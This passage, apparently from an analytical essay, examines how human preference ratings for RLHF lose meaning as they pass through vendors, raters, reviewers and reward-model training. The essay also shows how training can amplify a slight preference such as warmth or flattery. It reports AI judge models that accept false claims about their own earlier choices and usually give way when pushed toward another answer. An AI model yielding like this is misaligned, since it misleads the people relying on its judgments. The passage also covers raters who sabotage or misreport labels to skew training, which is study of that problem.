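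*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) examines raters who deliberately misreport their preferences. It proves that, under one method for combining the preferences of people who disagree, a single such rater can in the worst case make the trained model almost worthless to the group as a whole, even though a good model was possible. The proof assumes that raters care how the model behaves. Paid raters probably care more about keeping their jobs, so the result may apply better to users who campaign to change a model.

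### Ratings that arrive together

Vendors do batch judgments, as in Lambert's example of a contract with weekly deliveries. Suppose a vendor's raters make 1,000 judgments every day and the vendor delivers them once a week. The lab gets 7,000 judgments on one day and none on the other six, so daily deliveries have a standard deviation of about 2,450 even though the raters' output never changes. Batching delays the judgments and makes the lab's workload uneven, but it doesn't change the preferences they express. If 60% of the raters' judgments favor the shorter answer, so do 60% of the judgments in the delivery.

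A batch could still mislead a lab if its raters made similar errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that sustained stress may change which answers raters prefer. Raters working under the same conditions might shift in the same direction, and averaging their judgments would not remove the shift. The paper offers a hypothesis and a plan for testing it. Most of the public evidence on strain comes from safety labelling and content moderation rather than preference comparisons.

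Even a weak correlation between errors matters in a large batch. Under the standard formula, n correlated judgments are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, where r is the correlation between any two. If r is 0.05, a batch of 1,000 judgments is equivalent to only about 20 independent ones. A lab that looks only at the size of the batch will be far too confident in the result.

### Pay that changes

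VnExpress' *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* describes Musen, a Mercor project whose workers analysed videos for platforms such as Instagram and Facebook. They expected the project to last until December, but some reported pauses and shorter hours, and pay fell. A contractor told Business Insider that an earlier project had closed and been replaced by a similar one paying $10 less an hour. Foody says that Mercor pays an average of $95 an hour, compared with about $30 at Scale and Surge.

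A lab might order more ratings while they are cheap, as retailers do with discounted goods, and raters might work longer hours while pay is high. The volume of ratings could easily swing as a result, but their content would change only if pay affected who did the rating or how carefully they did it. Business Insider reports that xAI cut more than 500 data labellers in September 2025 as it shifted towards better-paid specialists. Specialists may prefer different answers from generalists, so a lab that makes such a switch might see a sudden change in preferences when only the raters have changed. It could check whether the two groups differ by having both rate some of the same answers.

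Bonuses can affect raters' care more directly. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes an experiment with 90 raters on the recruitment platform Prolific. Each set of tasks mixed seven ordinary comparisons with two "golden questions", whose right answers were almost certain. Raters earned a bonus if they got all the golden questions right, and their performance on these questions correlated with the quality of their other work.

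Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, argue that checking raters against experts works poorly for preferences, because people can reasonably differ. They propose checking whether raters are consistent with their own earlier answers. If a lab stopped paying bonuses for agreement with experts and paid them for self-consistency instead, raters would have less reason to guess what the experts think. The ratings might then change even if what users want did not. This is not evidence that changes in pay have made a model's behaviour swing.

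### Where the analogy fails

The formulas for amplification in the previous section assume that orders replenish stock. A retailer orders more than it has just sold because it wants to hold more stock. A lab doesn't use up a preference by training on it, so it has nothing to replenish, and putting its lead time into the formulas would give a meaningless number.

The model's behaviour is a better counterpart to stock. A lab can compare how often its chatbot flatters people with how often it should, and order corrections to close the gap. Goods on order then correspond to all the corrections that have not yet reached users: a rewritten guideline, ratings the vendor has not delivered, a model in training, or a finished model awaiting launch.

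A lab that forgot the corrections it had already ordered would overcorrect, just as players in Sterman's experiment ordered too much beer when they forgot what was already on its way. Suppose flattery is 15 points too high, each correction takes three months to reach users, and the lab orders a correction for half the visible gap every month. If it ignores earlier orders, it orders 7.5 points three times, or 22.5 in total, before the first correction arrives. If it subtracts them, it orders 7.5, 3.75 and about 1.9 points, or 13.1 in total. The mistake would be easy to make because users keep complaining about the old model in the meantime, but no public evidence shows how often labs make it.

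Feedback is also much easier to copy than goods. A case of diapers can go to only one shop, but a lab can send the same complaint, word for word, to everyone who might need it. People in distant layers can use these copies to check what their neighbours tell them. Copying also makes it easier for several teams to respond to the whole complaint at once.

The most important difference between orders and feedback is that feedback has a meaning, which raters can misread. A shop's orders may swing widely, but over time it orders roughly what it sells, so the average is about right. Nothing similar keeps the average right for feedback. If raters always read "fix my letter" as "rewrite my letter", the lab gets a steady signal that is consistently wrong. Bullwhip theory deals with swings around a correct average, so it is little help with this kind of error.

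### Random error makes preferences look weaker

Random errors shrink a majority preference, so a long chain of careless people isn't enough to explain amplification. Suppose that 60% of users prefer answer A to answer B, and that their judgments pass through three layers, each of which flips 10% of them at random. After the first layer, 90% of the judgments for A remain and 10% of those for B have switched to A, so A's share is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 58%. It falls to 56.4% after the second layer and 55.1% after the third.

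In general, if each of n layers flips a fraction e of the judgments and A's true share is p, its final share is:

p_n = 50% + (1 − 2e)^n × (p − 50%)

With e = 0.1, each layer keeps 80% of A's lead over an even split, so a 10-point lead shrinks to 8 points, then 6.4, then 5.1. No value of e makes the lead larger, so if a model exaggerates what users want, something other than random error must be the cause.

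Real error rates may be well above 10%. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people preferred the same answer both times in only 68.0% of all 75 comparisons. If every judgment has the same independent chance of being wrong, this implies an error rate of 20%, because two judgments agree when both are right or both are wrong, and 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Three layers this unreliable would turn 60% into 52.2%. The sample is small, so the true repeat rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 57% to 79%.

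Errors that favor one side have a different effect. If each layer flips 10% of the judgments for B but none of those for A, A's share grows from 60% to 70.8% after three layers. A guideline that rewards warmth too much could have this effect if A is the warmer answer. Adding raters will not always help either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that the usual training method assumes that people have a preference, that the task captures it, and that combining raters' judgments recovers it. Some people may have no preference until someone asks, so there would be none to recover.

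Random error can also make a preference appear to swing over time. Suppose A's true share alternates between 58% and 62% from week to week, so its variance is 4 (in squared percentage points). A layer that flips 10% of judgments reduces this to 2.56. But if the layer passes on only 100 judgments a week, chance adds about 24, and the variance of the measured share is nearly seven times that of the true share. With 10,000 judgments a week, chance adds about 0.24, and the ratio falls to 0.7. A team with small samples may therefore see swings in a preference that has hardly changed, and cause a real swing by reacting to them.

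### Three measures

The swing ratio compares how much a signal varies as it leaves a layer with how much it varied on entering:

Swing ratio = variance of the outgoing signal / variance of the incoming signal

A ratio above 1 means amplification, and a ratio below 1 means attenuation. The ratio for a whole path is the product of its layers' ratios. Two layers with ratios of 0.64 each and a third with a ratio of 4 give about 1.64, so a path can amplify overall even if most of its layers don't.

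Both signals need the same units, such as the weekly share of comparisons that favor the shorter answer. For a reward model, this is the share of pairs in which it scores the shorter answer higher. The test should also subtract the variance that chance would produce, which is p(1 − p)/n for a share p based on n independent judgments. It should follow one subject at a time, since combining subjects can hide swings, as combining products does in a shop. The textbook *Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025) cites work by Fransoo and Wouters on measuring the effect in real chains, where flows split and merge. Feedback paths also split and merge, so the incoming and outgoing signals should cover the same users and topics.

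Agreement with the source shows whether a layer preserves individual verdicts. Raw agreement is misleading, because two people who choose at random between two answers will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement between raters, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning agreement no better than chance. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two raters judged each of 175 pairs of conversations, guessing which system the user would find more satisfying or choosing "About the same". They agreed 47.4% of the time, but kappa was only 0.189. Some disagreement is normal. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation. Kappa averaged 0.33, and all five agreed on only about a quarter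 of the items.

Raters can agree with each other and still misjudge what users need. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested AI agents on computer tasks for simulated users, each of whom knew the full need behind a request. Two people then rated 990 results without seeing that need. They agreed more with an AI judge that also hadn't seen it (kappa of 0.52 and 0.60) than with the simulated users, whose ratings were better at separating success from failure. Real users may differ from simulated ones, but the result shows that two layers can agree because both lack the same information. Kappa also doesn't show the direction of errors, so it helps to count the errors in each direction.

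The third measure is the time from when the first user reacts, not when someone at the lab notices, to when the changed model reaches users. For example, if users start complaining on March 3, raters see the problem on March 17, the vendor delivers their ratings on March 24 and a new model launches on May 5, the total is 63 days. Faster rating would shorten this only slightly, because 42 of those days come after the ratings are delivered.

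### A trace test

The most direct way to apply these measures is to send items with known user verdicts through every layer and see what comes out. No public study appears to have done this. The nearest work covers a single handover. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), outside readers labelled the emotions in posts that their writers had already labelled. Kappa between the outside labels and the writers' own ranged from 0 to 0.45, and the study included AI models as well as people. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025) is closer in design, since both participants in a conversation and outsiders answered matching questions about it.

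A full test could work like this:

1. Users compare two answers to a prompt they have just written, pick one and explain why. Some judge the same pair again a few days later.
2. The lab hides the verdicts and explanations, puts the two answers in random order, and mixes the pairs into raters' ordinary work. Raters know that tests occur but not which items are tests.
3. The lab and vendor record the preferred answer after rating, after review, on delivery and after the lab's own filtering. The lab then trains a reward model without these pairs and records which answer it scores higher.
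4. The lab trains several copies of a small model on ratings from the usual path, and several more on the users' own verdicts about the same pairs. New users, who don't know which model is which, compare the results.
5. For two weeks, the lab raises the share of test pairs in which users preferred the shorter answer from 50% to 60%, then lowers it again. The size and date of the change at each layer give the swing ratio and the delay.

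The small models in step 4 are a control that shows what training does when the verdicts skip the raters and the vendor. Several copies are necessary because training runs can differ by chance. In step 5, a second stream of pairs should stay at 50% throughout, in case something else changes during those weeks. A few golden questions would help separate carelessness from honest disagreement. Logging raters' workload and what they had just been reading would also help; Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say preference data usually lack this information.

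The repeated judgments in step 1 set a realistic standard for raters. If users report the wrong preference 20% of the time, even a rater who understood them perfectly would match only 80% of their verdicts. A rater who matched 68% would agree with users as often as users agree with themselves when they repeat a judgment.

About 900 pairs are enough to estimate a 10% flip rate to within 2 percentage points either way, with 95% confidence. But raters have personal habits, so judgments by the same rater are not fully independent. If each rater judges ten test pairs and the correlation between their errors is 0.05, the test needs 1.45 times as many pairs, or about 1,300. To test whether errors favor one side, a lab would need about 190 flips for an 80% chance of detecting that 60% of them go one way. That requires roughly 2,800 pairs after the same adjustment. A separate result for each language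 would require a sample of this size in each.

Existing data could save some of the work. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) draws on Chinese conversations in which 90 real users planned things such as meals, gifts and trips, with satisfaction scores for 6,474 of the chatbot's replies. Because the scores are for single replies rather than comparisons between replies, they would suit a test of how well raters recognise dissatisfaction.

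The test should also record whether the chatbot did what the user asked. In *GAUGE* (2026), three people rated 150 conversations between AI agents and simulated users. The agent had failed at its task in 57.5% of the conversations they rated satisfactory, almost the same as the 57.3% failure rate in the whole sample. A feedback path could therefore pass on every rating perfectly and still teach the model to satisfy people without doing what they asked.

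## Finding where instructions and ratings change meaning

Labs want different things from raters, so whether a rating has lost its meaning depends on what the lab wanted it to mean. Suppose a lab asks 100 raters whether a chatbot's joke about a funeral is offensive, and 30 say yes, but the lab's designers see nothing wrong with it. The 30 raters may have made a mistake, or they may have told the lab something useful about its users.

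*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles that raters can have. Suppose 30 of 100 raters find a chatbot's joke offensive, but its designers don't. If the raters are an extension of the designers, their job is to apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, so the 30 raters are wrong and the lab can overrule them. If the raters provide evidence, they tell the lab something it doesn't know, such as whether a drug dose is safe or what a community thinks. If the lab wants to know how many people would take offence at the joke, the answer is 30%. If the raters have authority, they represent the public, like a small legislature, and have a right to help decide how the chatbot behaves. The 30 raters have then voted against the joke, and their votes count even though the designers disagree.

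The raters' role also determines which quality checks make sense. Screening raters against the designers' answers works well if raters are supposed to think like the designers, but if they are supposed to represent the public, it removes the people the lab needs to hear from. High agreement between raters is a good sign when a question has one right answer, but not when the lab is trying to find out how much people differ.

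In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic published papers that treated raters' judgment differently. OpenAI wrote that it was aligning its model to its researchers' preferences, and it used 75% agreement with those researchers as a soft cutoff for applicants. Anthropic let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and didn't filter them by agreement. Coyne finds inconsistencies in both approaches. OpenAI also selected raters partly for how well they thought they could recognise speech that was sensitive for different groups, which suggests it wanted their independent knowledge. Anthropic discussed hard cases with its workers on Slack, which diluted their independence. Accountability is also at risk if a company says that independent raters shaped its model but overrules them whenever they disagree with it.

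Coyne recommends choosing the raters' role separately for each kind of question. A company can reasonably decide its chatbot's tone itself, but it should ask the community what is offensive, ask people with relevant knowledge about drug doses, and give a representative group some authority over political controversies. Anyone mapping a feedback path can write the intended role next to each question, then look for the faults in the table below, which follows an instruction down to the rater and a judgment back up to the lab.

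| Step | Possible fault | How it shows in the data | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab to vendor | The vendor selects raters for the wrong role | Minority views shrink as the vendor removes raters | Keep removed raters' work and compare it with the rest |
| Guideline to rater | Raters understand a word differently | Each rater is consistent, but groups of raters differ | Ask raters to explain their answers |
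| Task format | Scoring and choosing give different results | The same rater contradicts an earlier verdict | Use both formats on a sample |
| Rater's judgment | The rater has no settled view | Repeated items get different answers | Repeat some items, far apart |
| Working conditions | Haste or strain changes judgments | Answers drift during shifts or after workload changes | Vary time limits at random; log workload |
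| Rater's submission | AI use, carelessness or sabotage | Very fast or unusually similar work | Hidden test items; flags for copied text |
| Review | Reviewers reject honest work | Reviewers differ in how much they reject | Give reviewers work of known origin |
| Lab's data processing | Software swaps or miscalculates labels | Reward-model scores move closer together | Compare a sample with the original records |

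### From the lab to the vendor

The choice of raters limits what their ratings can measure. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers collect training data, describes the raters Anthropic hired for its 2022 study. Most were experienced workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where Anthropic looked for the most prolific. All lived in the United States, 68% were white, about 80% were 45 or younger, and more than 70% had a university degree. They might be good at spotting confusing answers, but their ratings couldn't show what chatbot users worldwide find offensive.

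For its later models, Anthropic says that outside platforms are responsible for engaging and managing the workers. A vendor can then change the result without altering any ratings. For example, if it removes raters who often disagree with the majority, it might lose 15 of the original 100, all from the 30 who objected to the joke. The share who object then falls from 30% to about 18% (15 of 85), while the vendor's agreement statistics improve. This is good quality control if the lab wanted raters to apply its designers' judgment, but it weakens the signal if the lab wanted evidence about the public.

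### From the guideline to the rater

Many guidelines don't specify the rater's role. In its 2022 instructions, OpenAI asked raters to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne notes that one rater might apply company policy, another their own standards, and a third what most people would think. The lab then trains on a mixture of answers to different questions. Coyne suspects this is partly why raters often agree so little. It might help to ask more specific questions, such as "Which best fits company policy?" to get the designers' view, or "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" to learn what raters think about the public.

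Even raters who know their role may understand a criterion differently. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "helpful", which could mean informative, comforting or practical. A rater who always takes it to mean comforting will answer consistently, so consistency tests won't reveal the problem. The paper suggests interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they reach their judgments, and splitting broad criteria into narrower ones such as accuracy, completeness and clarity.

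A rule may also change meaning because of the rules around it. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested AI models that judge whether a chatbot's answer breaks a rule. In one example, the answer told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule on regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but found no violation when it checked OpenAI's whole Model Spec, which contains the rule. Inconsistencies like this were almost always in the lenient direction, and every model tested was less consistent with larger sets of rules.

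The experiment used AI judges, but human raters also work from long guidelines. A lab could give one group of raters a single rule and another group the full guideline, then have both judge the same answers. If the second group finds fewer violations of that rule, the guideline's length is probably weakening the rule's effect.

Raters can also drift from their instructions over time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists drift in raters' labels as a common source of error and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. A lab that repeats the same calibration items every month can distinguish a change in raters' standards from a change in the answers they rate.

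### Scoring answers or choosing between them

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested whether the format of a rating task affects raters' judgments. They took 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public preference data and recruited 33 students in a graduate computer science course. In one task, students scored each answer separately from 1 to 5, and in the other, they saw both answers together and chose A, B or neither. The same students did both tasks at different times, and two students judged each pair. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

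The two formats gave the same verdict 60% of the time, with a kappa of 0.50. Students preferred A in one format and B in the other in only 12% of cases; in the other mismatches, at least one format showed no preference. Some mismatches would have occurred even without a change of format. In the retest in the previous section, people repeated their choice only 68% of the time with the same format, although the two figures come from different tasks and aren't strictly comparable. Dsouza and Kovatchev didn't repeat either format, so their study can't separate the effect of the format from people's ordinary inconsistency.

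In the study, the pairs that caused strong disagreement in one format were mostly not the ones that caused it in the other (the overlap score was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1). Disagreement depended more on how the students were asked than on the answers themselves. When cleaning data, labs sometimes discard pairs that raters disagree about, assuming they are ambiguous, but this removes a somewhat arbitrary part of the data.

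The study also compared people with language models and again found different patterns of disagreement. It didn't compare people of different backgrounds or test different wordings of the same question, so it can't show whether wording matters more than who the raters are.

### Asking the same person twice

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two public datasets for raters who contradicted themselves. In PRISM, where people score chatbot answers on a 100-point scale, they found 44 cases in which someone scored exactly the same exchange at least 15 points apart. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The second case is easier to understand, because neutrality can seem either fair or evasive. People are unlikely to have strong views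 about a greeting, so the researchers recommend leaving such exchanges out of preference data or asking only whether they are acceptable.

These cases show that large contradictions happen, but not how often, because the researchers chose them for being contradictory. PluriHarms, a dataset about harm, gives a better idea of the rate. It includes three pairs of prompts that ask for nearly the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, the same person's harm ratings for the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. The rate could be quite different for other prompts, since this one comes from only three pairs.

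Inconsistent raters also tended to be more permissive. The more consistent half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues report that for 18.6% of prompts, removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. This would be a large effect for a lab that trains a safety filter on such verdicts.

The paper's appendix makes the result look less dramatic. Its simulation repeatedly picks five raters per prompt and takes a majority vote. Using only the more consistent half of raters reversed 17 verdicts, and using only the less consistent half reversed 11. *PluriHarms* (2026), which introduced the dataset, reports 150 prompts, so 17 reversals would be 11.3%. The 17 and 11 reversals together would be 18.7%, which suggests that the headline result may combine them. The dataset also deliberately includes prompts that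 people disagree about, where a few votes can change the verdict. Removing a random half of the raters would show how many reversals are due to chance.

Another reason not to remove these raters automatically is that the measure of inconsistency could flag people who make real distinctions. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within one theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random prompts, so someone who sees a real difference between a mild and a serious prompt about self-harm could look inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that whether removing such raters improves reward models is an open question.

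Repeating identical items avoids this problem. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with 15 to 20 repeats per person and at least 20 other items between the original and its repeat. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project. Adding reworded versions of some items would also show how sensitive raters are to wording. Screening raters by background is unlikely to work, because age, education, politics and personality explained almost none of the differences in consistency. *PluriHarms* reports that some of these traits did help explain which prompts people considered harmful, so disagreement between groups may be informative even where an individual's inconsistency is not.

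### Explanations for choices that people didn't make

Labs sometimes ask raters to explain their choices, partly as a check on quality. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how much these explanations prove. Fifty people on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After some comparisons, a new page showed the answer they had chosen and asked why it was better. For four pairs per person, the page secretly showed the answer they had rejected instead.

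Participants pointed out the swap in only 18 of 200 cases (9%), though they may have noticed others. Thirty-nine of the 50 people never objected. One participant chose an accurate explanation of why Lucifer is called the "morning star", then saw the rejected answer in its place, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet. The participant praised it as "specific and accurate". Psychologists call this failure to notice a changed choice "choice blindness", and earlier experiments found it with photographs of faces and with moral opinions.

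Participants made their original choices normally and the swap came afterwards, so the result doesn't mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong. The page showed only one answer, so participants had to notice the change from memory. Some probably noticed but said nothing, since 40% showed some awareness of the swaps, including nine people who never objected during the task but later described what had happened. Wu also counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly said that the answer wasn't the one they had picked.

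For a lab, this means that a rater's plausible explanation doesn't confirm a label. If software recorded A as B, most raters might not notice even if they saw the result. It would be safer to show them both answers again later, in a new order, and ask them to choose again. The participants' original choices weren't very reliable either, matching the labels already in Anthropic's dataset only 56.1% of the time (a kappa of about 0.12 if chance agreement is 50%).

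AI judges had different weaknesses. Wu told 15 models, released in 2024 and 2025, that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected this, but the others accepted it in 4–33% of cases. Some models relied on their own earlier reasoning to notice the mistake. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 1.5% of the time if it had explained its choice and 51.7% if it hadn't. When Wu instead argued that the other answer was much better, the typical model agreed 91% of the time. Newer models may do better, but replacing people with AI won't necessarily make preferences stable.

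### Time pressure and strain

A rater with little time may choose the longer or more confident answer without checking it. For the Communications Workers of America report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the union's Alphabet branch and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers and conducted 15 interviews. More than half of the workers who had an estimated time for each task said it was often too short to do the task accurately. And 87% of respondents said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. The report also lists unclear evaluation metrics among the problems workers face.

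These figures measure what workers said, not how accurate their work was. The union has an interest in better conditions, and the survey covers many kinds of data work besides preference comparisons. Still, a lab could test the complaint cheaply by randomly giving some raters more time, then comparing how often raters in each group repeat their own answers and get the golden questions right.

Stress might also change which answers raters prefer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect a shift towards answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional approval. Raters might still be stressed from reviewing violent content, or might encounter distressing conversations during preference work itself. If the hypothesis is right, preferences should shift most on prompts about topics such as grief and loneliness, and hardly at all on factual questions.

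The proposed audit has not yet produced evidence. Testing the hypothesis directly would require a lab's records of what each rater had seen, when they worked and what they chose. The planned pilot study would instead give 200 prompts to three versions of the open model Tulu 3 8B from successive stages of training. It could show whether the proposed measures of comforting language work, but not whether raters' stress caused that language.

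A lab with the right records could start by checking whether raters' preferences change during a shift, or after they begin seeing more distressing material. It would have to rule out changes in topic, model version and guidelines, because any of these could produce the same pattern. Randomly assigning raters to different kinds of work would give stronger evidence, but exposing people to distressing material just for a test would be hard to justify.

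### Raters who use AI or choose badly on purpose

Cox reported that contractors working on OpenAI's models have lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. One contractor said that people used it "all the time" and that the company had caught "tons" of them in a group of thousands. Another shared what appeared to be a termination letter and said they had needed "a little boost". Mercor told Cox that its contracts prohibit the practice and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI on a task. These accounts show that this happens, but nobody has published how common it is among raters for the large labs.

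*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had paid online workers to write free-text answers, 44 had seen signs of AI use. For the share of workers who use AI, the paper cites a 2023 estimate of 30–40% for text production and a 2025 study in which 34% of Prolific participants admitted using it for open-ended questions. The rate may be lower for preference comparisons, because picking A or B takes less effort than writing, but raters who must also write criticism have more reason to use AI.

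Raters' use of AI could distort feedback without making it look worse. If many raters ask the same chatbot for its opinion, their answers will tend to share its biases. They may also agree more often, since Dsouza and Kovatchev found that language models tend to agree with one another more than people do. A lab that judged quality by agreement would think the data had improved, even though it no longer reflected the raters' own preferences.

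Vendors employ reviewers to catch such work. Under the internal instructions that Cox obtained, reviewers may not use AI detection tools, which the document describes as unreliable, or use AI themselves, even for translation. They should look for signs such as repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast work, and judge the overall pattern rather than rely on one clue. They may not tell raters what made them suspicious, because this would help raters hide their use of AI. The rule makes sense, but it makes it harder for an honest rater to correct a reviewer's mistake. There is no public figure for how often these reviewers are right. A vendor could find out by giving them a mix of AI-written work and work that people wrote under supervision.

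Researchers also use technical barriers. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a study of posts about well-being, told participants not to use AI, blocked known browser agents (AI programs that operate a web browser) and flagged people who selected and copied text. It also put three attention checks in every set of 30 posts and discarded a participant's work on a set if they failed two. These measures won't stop someone from photographing the screen with a phone, but they slow cheating down.

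Carelessness can be a bigger problem than AI use. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) asked 41 online workers whether "they" was singular or plural in a sentence, and had to disregard 23 of them. This raised the cost of 100 usable judgments from $40.98 to $93.33. The high rate comes from one small study of a different task, so it is weak evidence about vendors that screen and train their raters.

A contractor who had worked for various AI companies told Cox about either choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. This is one person's account, and the contractor wasn't sure these ratings made much difference, because hundreds of others were rating too. The effect depends on how many raters do this and how reward models respond to wrong labels.

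### How many wrong labels a reward model can absorb

In a separate experiment, Wu trained reward models on Anthropic's 160,800 preference comparisons after randomly reversing between 0% and 50% of the labels. Wu trained several copies of two models, one with 86 million weights and one with 2 billion, and tested them on 8,552 comparisons with their original labels.

The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16% of labels were wrong for the smaller model, and about 33% for the larger one. But a common measure of quality, the share of pairs in which the preferred answer scores higher, dropped by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were reversed. It stayed above 61% for the smaller model with 30% reversed, and reached the 50% expected by chance only when half the labels were wrong.

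Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if 90% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, A's score should be about 2.2 higher. Reversing 10% of labels at random reduces A's share to 82% and the gap to about 1.5, almost a third smaller. A still wins, so a test that only checks which answer has the higher score won't detect the reversed labels.

A smaller gap isn't always harmful, because a lab could partly compensate by making the language model respond more strongly to each difference in score. Changes in the order of answers, or a reward model that starts rewarding the wrong thing, are more worrying, and Wu found signs of both. With 30% of labels reversed at random, the smaller model changed its preference in about 20% of test pairs, and the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.29. When Wu instead reversed the 30% of labels for which the two scores were closest,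 the preference changed in 40% of pairs. Raters are probably least certain about such close calls, so real mistakes may do more harm than the same number of random ones.

A rater who picks at random reverses about half of the choices they would have made, so about a third of all raters would have to do this to make 16% of the labels wrong. A single careless contractor among hundreds would hardly matter. But these percentages count only errors added to data that already contained the original raters' mistakes, so they aren't a safe limit for the total error rate.

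Errors in data processing can affect many labels at once. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Correcting it changed which answer was preferred in nearly half of all examples, and people found it only by inspecting the data manually, months after the dataset's release. A lab can look for such errors by comparing a random sample of its final labels with the raters' original submissions. It can also keep a small set of carefully checked comparisons and track both which answer wins and the size of the score gaps. Wu could detect even 10% corruption statistically, but this required training several models.

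### When more raters help

Labs collect many ratings, and individual mistakes mostly cancel out if they are independent. Suppose each rater picks the better answer 80% of the time, and the lab goes with the majority. The majority is right 94% of the time with five raters and 99% with 11.

But suppose that for one prompt in ten, the guideline leads raters to misunderstand what the user wants, so that each of them picks the wrong answer 80% of the time. Adding raters then makes the lab more certain of the wrong verdict on those prompts:

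| Raters per comparison | Majority right, independent mistakes only | Majority right, with a shared misunderstanding on 10% of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 74.0% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 85.4% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 89.1% |
| 101 | Nearly 100% | 90.0% |

Adding raters still improves overall accuracy, but it can't raise it above 90%. Agreement rates can't be used to identify the prompts that raters misunderstand, because raters agree just as often on those as on the others.

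Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make a similar point about stress. If 20% of judgments come from raters under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, that answer's overall share rises by 3 points. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the effect. Collecting more judgments would not remove a consistent shift like this, even if every rater worked independently.

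To find mistakes that its raters share, a lab needs judgments from people who are unlikely to make the same ones. It could send the same comparisons to a second vendor with different raters and a separately written guideline, or to the users who wrote the prompts. An 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two groups requires about 4,400 independent judgments from each, and more if raters within a group make similar errors. Two vendors that recruit from the same pool may make the same mistake, and their results would then match even though both were wrong.

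## Finding where training magnifies a small preference

Even accurate ratings can produce a model that behaves very differently from what raters asked for. Reinforcement learning favors the answers with the highest scores, so a model can end up almost always giving the kind of answer that scores only slightly higher than the alternatives.

### From 55% to 89%

Rearranging the Bradley–Terry formula gives the difference between two answers' scores when a share p of raters prefers A to B:

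r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose 60% of raters prefer a warm answer to a cool one, and their judgments pass through three layers that each flip 10% of them. About 55.1% of the resulting judgments favor the warm answer, so the difference in scores is ln(0.551/0.449), or about 0.205.

If training pursued the score alone, the model would end up giving only the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. Labs therefore usually subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. The best balance between reward and penalty gives each answer this probability:

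new probability = original probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. β (beta) sets how strongly the penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, and a smaller β means a weaker penalty.

Suppose the model is warm half the time before training. At β = 0.1, warm answers become about 7.7 times as likely as cool ones (exp(0.205/0.1)), so the model gives them 89% of the time. At β = 0.05, they become 60 times as likely, and the model gives them 98% of the time. At β = 1, the model would be warm 55.1% of the time, matching the raters.

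Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Training a second time on the same reward, starting from the first round's model, also has this effect. At β = 0.1, warm answers rise from 50% to 89% in the first round and to 98% in the second. A lab that builds each model on the last one could therefore keep strengthening a habit even if raters' opinions stay the same.

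Real training only approximates this formula, through many small updates. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), which studies training on tasks with checkable answers, derives that each update changes an answer's probability in proportion to its current probability. Rare habits therefore grow slowly at first. If the model started out warm only 1% of the time, the formula would raise this to 7% at β = 0.1 and 38% at β = 0.05.

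Amplification can be reasonable. If a lab knows nothing about individual users, always giving the warm answer pleases 55.1% of them. Mixing warm and cool answers in proportion to users' tastes pleases only about 50.5%, because many people get the kind they didn't want. But with amplification, the 44.9% who prefer cool answers will almost never get one. Amplification is also a poor result when people like something in the moment that isn't good for them, such as flattery.

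### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

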